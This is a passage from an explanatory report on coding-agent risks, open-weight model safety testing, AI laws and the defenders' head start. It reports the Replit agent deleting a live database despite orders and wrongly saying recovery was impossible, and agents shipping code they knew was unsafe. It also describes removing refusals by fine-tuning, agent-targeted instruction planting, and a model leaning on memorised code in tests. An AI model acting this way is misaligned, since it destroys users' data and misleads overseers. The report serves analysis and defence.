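In about a fifth of the runs where a flaw came back, the agent acknowledged the risk in its own record but delivered the unsafe code anyway. It often added a warning or a comment instead of fixing the problem. A person who never opens the file won't see a comment in the code.

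The evidence on how well users of today's agents spot faults is mostly indirect. Anthropic's paid testers, described in the previous section, approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, even though each appeared on screen with a request for permission. Flaws inside thousands of lines of code should be harder to notice.

In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, people who seemed new to a task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those with at least intermediate knowledge. When a session ran into trouble, the novices were also much more likely to give up without producing any code, though that is safer than publishing something that only seems to work. Claude rated each user's expertise partly by how often they corrected it, so the study can't separately measure whether experts notice more mistakes. It also didn't measure overconfidence.

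Many security tools do not yet account for this way of working. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey from November, found that most defences and benchmarks still assume an assistant that only makes suggestions.

### Replit and the missing second database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the business software community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that helps people build and host software. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

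Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. After some database queries returned empty results, the agent ran destructive commands on the live data.

The missing precaution was a separate database for development. Software teams commonly test changes on a copy of their data or on made-up records, so that a mistake doesn't affect customers. Replit used one database for both development and live data. SaaStr had assumed there were two and expected the platform to have set them up. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, more or less accepted this, writing in a post that such a deletion "should never be possible" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

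Rollback worked, but Lemkin nearly didn't use it. The agent's replies stated that recovery was impossible, although The Stack points out that Replit's documentation said rollback covered database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to that documentation. Lemkin recovered the data himself, and later told Fortune he would now challenge a claim like that.

Replit soon began separating the two databases by default, as Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to the development database and has the agent read live data through a read-only copy. This is much stronger protection than Lemkin's warnings because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. It also protects customers who have never heard of a development database.

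### Moltbook and the missing access rules

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted a lot of attention in January 2026. Its founder announced that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. *Hacking Moltbook* describes how researchers at the security company Wiz browsed the site as ordinary users. Within minutes, they found a key to its database in the code the site sent to every visitor's browser.

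The key was for Supabase, which hosted Moltbook's database. Supabase's public keys are safe to expose if the owner has set up **row-level security**, which limits the records each visitor can read or change. Moltbook had not set it up, so the key gave access to 1.5 million agents' login tokens, about 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private conversations, some of which contained keys to users' OpenAI accounts. Visitors could also edit any post, so an attacker could have planted malicious instructions for the agents that read the site.

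Moltbook's team responded quickly but relied on Wiz to find what was still exposed. The first repair protected some of the private data but left the posts open to editing. Wiz then found more exposed tables, and the team finished the fourth round of repairs just over three hours after Wiz first made contact.

Supabase expected the builder to set the access rules. The founder had left the coding to AI, and nobody checked whether the AI had set them. The danger was known. Deng and colleagues cite an official vulnerability record from 2025 describing inadequate row-level security in sites made with Lovable. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that the company had found the same exposure in many other vibe-coded applications.

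Lemkin could see that his data was gone, but Moltbook's users had no such warning. The site seemed to work normally while strangers could read their messages.

### Amateurs who build models

Coding agents can help people make AI models as well as websites. Suppose a vet with no training in machine learning asks an agent to fine-tune a model that detects fractures in X-rays of dogs, and the agent reports 96% accuracy. If X-rays of the same dogs appear in both the training images and the test images, the model may have learned to recognise those dogs rather than fractures. A specialist would check for this, but the vet may not know to. She may also not know that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a general model's safeguards, as the tests in section 5 showed.

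Agents can already do some very skilled work on models. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how an internal research model made more than 30 open-source biology models about four times faster on average in under four weeks. This is a company's showcase of a model that the public can't use, so it is weak evidence about what an amateur could achieve. Success is also unusually easy to check in this task, because anyone can measure the speed and compare the new predictions with the old ones, whereas checking that a newly fine-tuned model is safe is much harder.

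Z.ai's automated training, described in section 2, is closer to what an amateur might attempt. But Z.ai's specialists knew to test their automatic graders before relying on them, and an amateur might not. Knowing dogs would help the vet notice an absurd diagnosis, but not a flawed experiment.

### Can AI check the code instead?

If the builder can't review the code, another AI might be able to, and Deng and colleagues' audit is good evidence for this. Their AI auditors reported 2,125 distinct suspected flaws. The agent that tried to confirm them kept 1,287, and human reviewers accepted 92% of those. The audit used about 14 million tokens and 39 minutes of computing time per application, so somebody could have found most of these flaws before publication without hiring a security expert.

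In the reruns, however, asking the agent to review its own changes reduced the flaws only from 25.7% to 23.8%, while adding specific security instructions to the harness more than halved them. An AI reviewer probably needs to be told what to look for, as a human reviewer does.

Logic bugs, which break a rule about how the software should behave, are hard to find even with good tools because they often don't cause a crash that an automatic test would detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using AI to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best.

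A more ambitious answer is **formal verification**, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. In *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann writes that he would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. A model may write nonsense in a proof, but a small, reliable program called a proof checker will reject any invalid step, and the model can try again.

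Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how, in October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, once took experts 20 person-years.

The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many unusual inputs to see if it fails. Claude turned these tests into precise statements and proved that they hold for every input up to a set size, not just the inputs a fuzz test tries. OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site, reports that the proofs ran to about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs in the process.

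According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee covers only 239 entry points into the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of one kind of computer. Within those limits, the programs will not crash, misuse memory or fail their built-in checks.

Moltbook could have passed a test like that, because it could expose its users' messages without crashing. To catch the leak, somebody would have had to state the rule that strangers must not read those messages. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes the general point that a proof covers only the specification and model behind it, so writing these has become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but the point is sound. A builder who doesn't know that a rule is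 missing won't ask for a proof of it.

Many applications need the same rules. Almost every site with private messages should keep them private, so a tool could supply that rule without asking the builder. Deng and colleagues recommend turning such requirements into automatic checks and stopping an agent from finishing while a known risk remains.

### Who would switch the checks on?

Careless builders probably won't look for these tools. In the reruns, asking for production-ready code more than halved the flaws at almost no cost, but the builder has to know to ask. Someone who thinks the site is finished has no reason to order an audit, let alone a formal proof.

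Companies that make coding tools can turn the checks on for everyone, as Replit did when it separated its databases. Proving shared libraries correct can help in a similar way, since an application that uses one may benefit even if its builder has never heard of verification.

Tool companies don't always have a strong reason to check code before it is published. A check that delays publication annoys the customer, while the harm from a leak may fall on the customer's users. Replit changed its default after a customer publicly lost data. Someone who builds with an open model and a home-made harness may get no checks from any company.

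Even that builder usually needs somewhere to host the result. Nearly all the applications Deng and colleagues collected were web applications, so a hosting company or database provider could refuse to publish one that exposes private records to everyone, whichever model wrote it. Wiz recommends that hosting platforms scan for exposed keys and unsafe settings. Such a scan could have caught Moltbook's mistake before anyone joined, but it would not find the error in the vet's X-ray model.

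## Do safety tests and laws for large developers cover everyone else?

A builder who can't check a finished program may still hope that someone has checked the model behind it. The largest developers test their models before release, and some governments now require them to publish how they test. The argument that **tests and laws catch danger** holds only if regulators can find the developers, the developers test honestly, and the model hasn't changed since it passed.

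### From tests to a safety case

A **safety framework** starts with a list of dangers. OpenAI's covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. For each danger, the framework describes levels of ability, and a model that reaches one of them needs extra protections. In biology, for example, a model reaches the "High" level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

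It would be unsafe to test whether a model can help novices make a pathogen by asking them to make one. OpenAI instead mostly uses harmless tasks, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol, and compares the model's scores with those of human experts. It then makes an overall judgement that also considers who might attack and what safeguards are available.

A **safety case** is an argument, based on such results, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose a company wants to release a model with extensive knowledge of viruses. It can argue that the model isn't capable of causing harm, because it gets too many practical steps wrong to help a novice much. Or it can argue that safeguards prevent harm, because filters block dangerous answers and good security prevents theft of the weights.

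Until 2025, the leading companies mostly made the first claim. That year Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all acknowledged that their strongest models might give extremists serious help with biological weapons, so they now have to rely on the second claim.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't rely on filters, refusals or security against theft to prevent misuse, because anyone can download the weights, leave out the filters and train away the refusals.

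The first claim is more durable, because removing a model's refusals doesn't teach it any virology. But the claim can become false if somebody trains the model further. To make this claim for an open model, a developer has to show what the model could do after a skilled outsider had modified it.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

OpenAI tried to show this before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Its researchers imagined an attacker who had millions of dollars to spend on computing and was good at training models, but could not have built one this capable from scratch. They then played the attacker, using the company's best training methods.

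They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability. They then trained it further in two subjects:

- **Biology.** The model practised answering expert questions with a web browser. Early experiments had shown that it was weakest at correcting laboratory protocols, so the researchers had another model, o3, insert mistakes into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.
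- **Hacking.** The model practised on 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers blocked websites that contained the solutions.

They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below the High level. In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at correcting protocols. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

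The hacking practice made very little difference. The altered model stayed below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. That might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but an attacker who fails hundreds of times on a live network is likely to be noticed.

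According to OpenAI's model card, the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either subject. OpenAI's comparison with other open models probably overestimated what gpt-oss added in biology, because the company had not given those models the same hostile training.

The independent evaluator METR reviewed the method, but under a confidentiality agreement and within limits that OpenAI set, such as recommending only changes that OpenAI could make in 14 working days. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR considered six recommendations urgent and found that OpenAI had carried out all but one, which was to explain clearly what would count as High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them, so outsiders who read the scores can't check which scores would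 count as High.

### What a stranger could add later

The hacking result is the most likely to go out of date. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too soon on promising ideas, problems that have little to do with hacking. Developers have since worked hard on these weaknesses because customers want agents that can finish long jobs. Z.ai's rapid gains with GLM-5.3 show how much post-training alone can add.

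OpenAI lists several changes that might have produced a more dangerous model, including a better harness, more varied training data and further pretraining on the documents it had filtered out. The best way to find out whether gpt-oss-120b would still pass is to repeat the test with the methods of late 2026.

The test also left out some people who could alter the model. METR notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider anyone with more resources than the imagined attacker. If a biology start-up retrained the model extensively for legitimate reasons and published the result, others could build on that version.

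The problem is bigger for newer open models, because they start out more capable. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025. CAISI estimated that the open model GLM-5.2 roughly matched GPT-5.2, which came out about five months after ChatGPT Agent. General ability is an imperfect guide to ability in biology, and a developer may have filtered its training data well. But the best open models have probably reached the level of ability at which OpenAI stopped claiming that its own models couldn't do the harm. The developers of those open models may therefore be unable to make either claim convincingly.

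### What other open developers publish

OpenAI published its safety-testing method, its scores and a list of the outside advice it had rejected. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), they write that Meta had released its most advanced open models earlier in 2025 without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework. One company can therefore withhold a model it considers too dangerous while another releases a similar one it has barely tested.

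In 2026, Z.ai published GLM-5.3's hacking scores, which is more than some developers do. But those scores describe the model as Z.ai trained it, while a worst-case test measures what it could do after someone else modified it. Outsiders have supplied some of the missing evidence. For example, Anthropic's researchers tested GLM-5.3 with its restrictions removed. Such tests can warn defenders and influence the next release, but they come too late to stop the release of the tested model.

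### Whom the laws bind

Most of the new laws that require testing and reporting apply only to the largest developers, defined by revenue or by the amount of computing used to build a model. Lawmakers measure computing in operations, which are single calculations such as a multiplication.

| Law | Who has the strictest duties | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
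| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| The EU's AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure |

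The revenue limits spare small companies the cost of compliance, but they also mean that a start-up with 30 employees could publish a dangerous model and have no duties under New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 places some lighter duties on smaller companies that cross its computing threshold. But the threshold counts only the computing a developer used itself, so someone who downloads a huge model and spends $200 removing its safeguards is not a frontier developer under the law.

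The EU's law covers more developers, including foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. It exempts openly licensed models from some paperwork unless they pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The EU's voluntary code of practice recognizes that developers can hardly monitor open models after release. According to Özcan and colleagues, it calls for them to focus instead on safeguards before release and on warning the people who will build on the model.

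Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the change takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Few harmful changes take anywhere near that much, and removing a model's refusals takes very little. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on filtered models, described in section 5, used about 300 million tokens of text. GLM-5's pretraining used 27 trillion, about 90,000 times as many.

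Congress was considering stronger rules in late 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December, describes three proposals, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which is the right time to review an open one. The AI Kill Switch Act instead deals with systems already in use.

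Ordinary law does cover everyone else. Breaking into a hospital's network is a crime no matter which AI model the attacker used, and a café owner in France has to protect customers' phone numbers even if an AI wrote the booking page. But courts mostly act after the harm is done, and only if somebody can find the person responsible.

### The shrinking threshold

A fixed computing threshold also covers less each year, because developers keep finding cheaper ways to reach the same ability. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. If a model needs 10²⁶ operations today, a developer could match it t years later with:

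10²⁶ / 6ᵗ

That is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. In about 15 months, a model as capable as one that just exceeds California's threshold today would fall below the EU's lower threshold, though it would be just as able to help a criminal.

Some models may already fall below both California's and the EU's training-compute thresholds. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each parameter the model uses to process each token. If GLM-5 uses about 40 billion parameters per token, as GLM-5.3 does, its pretraining took roughly 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fifteenth of California's threshold and two-thirds of the EU's. This estimate leaves out post-training, which also counts and could push a later version over the EU threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk.

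Even some leading developers' models fall below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer operations than that.

Regulators could divide the computing threshold by six every year. It would then keep covering the same level of ability, but it would also apply to more and more organisations, eventually including ordinary start-ups and university laboratories. They could instead base the threshold on what a model can do. This fits the danger better, but somebody has to test a model to learn its abilities, so a regulator would first need to know the model exists. The amount of computing is a useful first filter because a developer can estimate it before training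 starts.

### The June 2026 order

In June 2026 the US government showed how much power it has over a closed model. Anthropic released the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order to pull its top AI models*).

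Anthropic took both models offline to comply with the order (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). For 18 days, the government had been able to control who could use the models with a single order to one company.

GLM-5.2 drew wide attention in the industry on the weekend of 20 and 21 June, just over a week after the order. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* describes it as matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at working as an agent. CAISI later found it clearly weaker on private tests, and Opus 4.8 was itself older than the restricted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the public did not get a substitute for them. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 before the order, so the timing was probably a coincidence.

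Still, foreigners who had just lost access to Anthropic's best models could download GLM-5.2, a capable Chinese model from Z.ai. The government's reported concern, that users could get around the safeguards, applied even more strongly to GLM-5.2, because users could remove its safeguards. But no order to Z.ai could have taken back the copies people had already downloaded.

### Slowing the leaders

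Some AI leaders now want the law to slow them down. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. The legislation would also let the government block a dangerous model during training as well as before release.

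Amodei's most original proposal is a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. The aim is to prevent AI systems from designing one successor after another faster than people can follow. In September he had also suggested limiting the computing power that companies use for research, but he now prefers to block models that reach a certain level of ability without matching safeguards (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0*).

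In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much time the waiting period would gain. If the waiting period began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are very uncertain.

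Whether a law that delays the leading developers also delays open models depends on how followers keep up. Suppose open models are six months behind and a new law delays the leaders by two months. If followers mainly copy the leaders, open models will also arrive two months later, which gives the world more time to prepare for dangerous ones, and the gap will stay at six months. If followers make the same discoveries themselves, open models will arrive on schedule, with no extra time to prepare, and the gap will shrink to four months. Followers do some of both, so the actual effect is probably in between.

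A slowdown can still be worthwhile in the second case. The danger of AI systems designing their successors arises first in the laboratories with the most capable systems, so slowing those laboratories directly reduces the danger, but only until a developer that hasn't slowed down catches up.

The main disagreement is over how much time safety research needs. Lifland thinks it needs many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, which David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put at six to nine months in June 2026. Lifland therefore wants an immediate pause in AI research and an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and can slow China down in other ways, mainly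 by restricting chips. If Lifland is right about how long safety research needs, Amodei's plan would not provide enough time even if it worked perfectly.

At least some followers don't much want to slow down. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September that if he held back his company's training, other companies' models "would develop all the same". He also argued that the most advanced AI should be open and cheap, because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share it (Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). This is one researcher's personal view, but someone who fears a few American companies more than an accident will see their slowdown as a chance to catch up.

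### Rules for the layers with few developers

Laws can be useful without reaching every hobbyist, because only one or two dozen organisations pretrain leading models, fairly few companies can host the largest ones, and very few make the chips.

Amodei's policy on open models focuses on these layers. By July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering a ban on US companies using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei replied in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that Anthropic had never called for banning open models, and that those without dangerous abilities were a public good. According to *Anthropic Rejects Open-Weight AI Ban, Focuses on Safety* (2026), by the Indian news agency ANI, he instead wanted to keep advanced chips from authoritarian governments, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for powerful models, open or closed.

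Mandatory tests suit open models well, because nobody can prevent a release once the weights are published. A law could require every pretrainer to attack its own model as OpenAI did, and have an outside body decide what counts as a pass. This would in effect ban developers from publishing the weights of any model that failed. That may be the right outcome for a model that could help cause an epidemic, but people who support mandatory tests and oppose bans should expect the tests to result in bans more often as models improve. Özcan and colleagues suggest a compromise in which developers share the weights of the most capable models only with verified users, for approved purposes.

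The larger difficulty is that many of the best open models come from China. An American law could stop American hosts and businesses from offering an untested Chinese model. That would protect many ordinary customers, but not anyone attacked by a criminal who runs the model on a private server. China could regulate Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba directly. Its 2023 rules for generative AI already apply to open models, but Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that the rules dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with dangerous abilities. In September 2026 the United States took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but falls far short of a shared safety test.

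Rules on pretrainers will also have to cover more organisations over time. Suppose a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, training an equally capable model two years later would cost about $4 million, which is within the budget OpenAI gave its imagined attacker.

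## Does the leaders' head start give defenders enough time?

Delaying a dangerous ability helps only if people prepare during the delay, whether it comes from a law or from the time open models take to catch up. According to the argument that **the leaders' head start protects**, careful developers reach each dangerous ability first. They notice it, warn the people it could harm and help them prepare, so that an equally capable open model does much less damage when it arrives.

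This argument fits a world of many developers better than most safety arguments do, because it assumes that careless people will eventually get the ability. It requires only that they get it late and that the leaders use the time before then well.

### Alexander's six months and Toner's buffer

Scott Alexander applies the argument to an AI takeover in *Open Questions On Open Weights*. If the closed models are aligned and an open model is dangerous, he expects the closed ones to have about six months to warn people and plan a defence. He thinks the defenders would still have the advantage after that. But he also says preparing for a superintelligence could take years of research, so the six months help only if somebody has already learned how to align AI.

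For hacking, Alexander instead expects governments to ignore the warnings, watch criminals do billions of dollars of damage, and then ban open models, because he thinks governments hate preparing for disasters but love reacting to them. A ban might stop the next release, but the criminals would still have the model they had just used.

Helen Toner gave a more general version in a 2025 essay. When a leading developer first reaches a new ability, hardly anyone else can afford to copy it, but the cost falls quickly and the ability spreads. Toner calls the time in between an **adaptation buffer**. She thinks governments should use it to make society harder to hurt, which she considers more realistic and less controlling than trying to stop the spread for good. A 2026 Lawfare article similarly argued that governments should prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model like Anthropic's Mythos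 5 on a desktop computer, and worry less about guardrails and export bans.

### How much time is left over?

To protect people from a software flaw, somebody has to find it, somebody has to write a repair, and the owners of the affected computers have to install it. The time to spare is therefore:

spare time = lag − (time to find + time to repair + time to install)

Suppose that an open model matches the leaders after 140 days, and that defenders need 30 days to find a flaw, 60 to repair it and 90 to get the repair installed everywhere. The work takes 180 days, so for 40 days attackers have a capable model while some computers are still unprotected.

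The table shows how the result changes with the time each step takes. All the figures are invented, apart from the lag.

| Case | Find | Repair | Install | Spare time with a lag of 140 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 30 | 60 | 90 | −40 |
| AI finds the flaw at once | 0 | 60 | 90 | −10 |
| AI also halves the repair time | 0 | 30 | 90 | 20 |
| Slow finding and repair, but automatic updates | 30 | 60 | 7 | 43 |
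| A hospital machine that gets one update a year | 30 | 60 | 365 | −315 |

In this example, even finding flaws instantly would not be enough for defenders to finish in time. Automatic updates help much more. With Alexander's lag of six months instead of 140 days, the defenders in the first row would finish about three days early, so a modest error in estimating the lag can change whether they finish in time.

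A shortfall leaves only some owners exposed. If owners install the repair at a steady rate over the 90 days, 56% of them will have it when the open model arrives. Attackers also need time to set up the model, choose a target and turn a flaw into a working attack. But publishing a repair can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Owners who are slow to install the repair may then be in more danger than before it was published.

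### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic put the head-start argument into practice in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* attributes the skill to training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers were most concerned by the model's ability to combine several weaknesses into a complete attack.

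Anthropic gave defenders access to the model through Project Glasswing instead of putting it on general sale. Members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic gave them $100 million in credits for using the model, and another $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. The aim was to find and repair flaws before a similar model became widely available.

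The initial conditions could hardly have been better for the argument. One company had the ability, recognised the danger, told the public and gave the tool to people who could repair the software.

The open models arrived sooner than Anthropic expected. In May, Cheng and colleagues forecast that models at this level would be widely available in 6 to 12 months, according to a Chinese summary of their post, jixiaxue 知识库's *衡量大语言模型开发漏洞利用的能力* (2026). Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 25 August, 140 days after the Mythos announcement and 95 days after the forecast. A company that had planned to finish its repairs six months after the forecast would have been about three months late.

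Anthropic's lead over other closed developers was even shorter. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month as Mythos Preview, matched it on a range of hacking tests. But GPT-5.5 was a closed model, so OpenAI could still monitor its users.

Government action also delayed defenders somewhat. The June order described in the previous section was meant to keep a hacking tool from foreigners, but it also affected the people repairing American software. They lost access to Mythos 5, a stronger successor, three days after its release. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that about two weeks passed before officials let roughly 100 vetted American organisations, most of them from Glasswing, use it again.

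Defenders might have had more time if Glasswing had begun earlier. Cloutier and colleagues' estimate in section 2 implies that Anthropic had Mythos by about mid-February, some seven weeks before announcing it. In the example, starting seven weeks earlier would have turned the 40-day shortfall into about ten days to spare. But the estimate is rough, and Anthropic needed part of that time to discover what the model could do.

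### Had GLM-5.3 really caught up?

The lag was 140 days only if GLM-5.3 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. In a study published on 29 September, Anthropic's researchers tested this by having both models try to build working attacks on a web browser. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026), a post on the blog of the hosting company Donweb. The difference is small enough to be chance.

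In the study, Fasano and colleagues also found that the simple techniques described in section 5, which usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards, never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. This comparison is most relevant to people who use GLM-5.3 as Z.ai published it, since stronger safeguards would have delayed a skilled attacker only a little. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help defenders.

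Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in results that could persuade customers and governments that open ones are dangerous. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) describes the study as part of a dispute between Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who wants more open American models. Huang also has a commercial interest, because Nvidia sells the chips used to run those models. But Anthropic sells Mythos, so it has little to gain from exaggerating how well a free rival performs. The count of successful attacks is therefore easier to trust than Anthropic's judgement of how dangerous they are overall.

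Other estimates of the gap are larger. On 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index to estimate a lag of six to seven months. If defenders need 180 days, they would finish about two months after open-weight models catch up if the lag is four months, but slightly before if it is six and a half.

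The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out a whole attack in 13 simulated scenarios, based partly on real incidents. The model refused nothing and completed three scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine out of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test. So GLM-5.3 had nearly matched April's leading models at building a single attack, but was far behind October's leading models at longer operations.

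In one test, Irregular added flaws to open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that code the model had memorised played a part in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can notice what has changed. A real attacker looking for an unknown flaw has no correct original to compare with, so such a test may make the model look more dangerous than it is. Closed models did the same thing, so this doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is further behind them.

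By August the vetted defenders also had a better model, Mythos 5, than the one they started with. The journalists Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5. The two models were about level at finding and confirming flaws, but in a two-hour test of turning flaws into attacks, Mythos 5 completed 181 tasks and GLM-5.3 completed 105. The leaders' head start therefore begins again with each new model. This helps defenders who are short of flaws to repair, but by then most of them had more flaws than they could repair.

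### Did defenders use the time?

Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, but repairs were slower. Infosecurity Magazine wrote in November that the security firm VulnCheck had reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the people who maintain the software. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about.

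That figure probably understates the repairs. A company can fix a flaw it finds in its own product without an entry on Anthropic's list, and a maintainer may fix one long before anybody updates the list. Dividing 217 by 10,000 would also be a mistake, because the two counts may cover different flaws. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security. But those fixes came after the head start had ended in August.

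The difference between Microsoft and the list is roughly what one would expect, since Microsoft has thousands of engineers and a system for sending updates to its customers, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. A volunteer who receives forty reports in a week has to check that each flaw is real, write a fix and make sure it doesn't break anything else. AI can help with all of this, and Glasswing's members could use their credits for fixes as well as searches. But a maintainer still has to take responsibility for each change, and there are no more maintainers than before.

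Glasswing also focused on software that many people share, so it would not have examined the café's booking page from section 1. Most of the live applications that Deng and colleagues audited had exploitable flaws, and people publish more like them every day. Defenders may never start work on such an application because nobody is looking for its flaws, while an attacker with an open model can search thousands of them.

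The head start therefore protects people better when they use software from a few well-organised suppliers than when they build their own. If many people build their own, a warning to the suppliers reaches a smaller share of the software that needs repair.

### Did serious harm follow?

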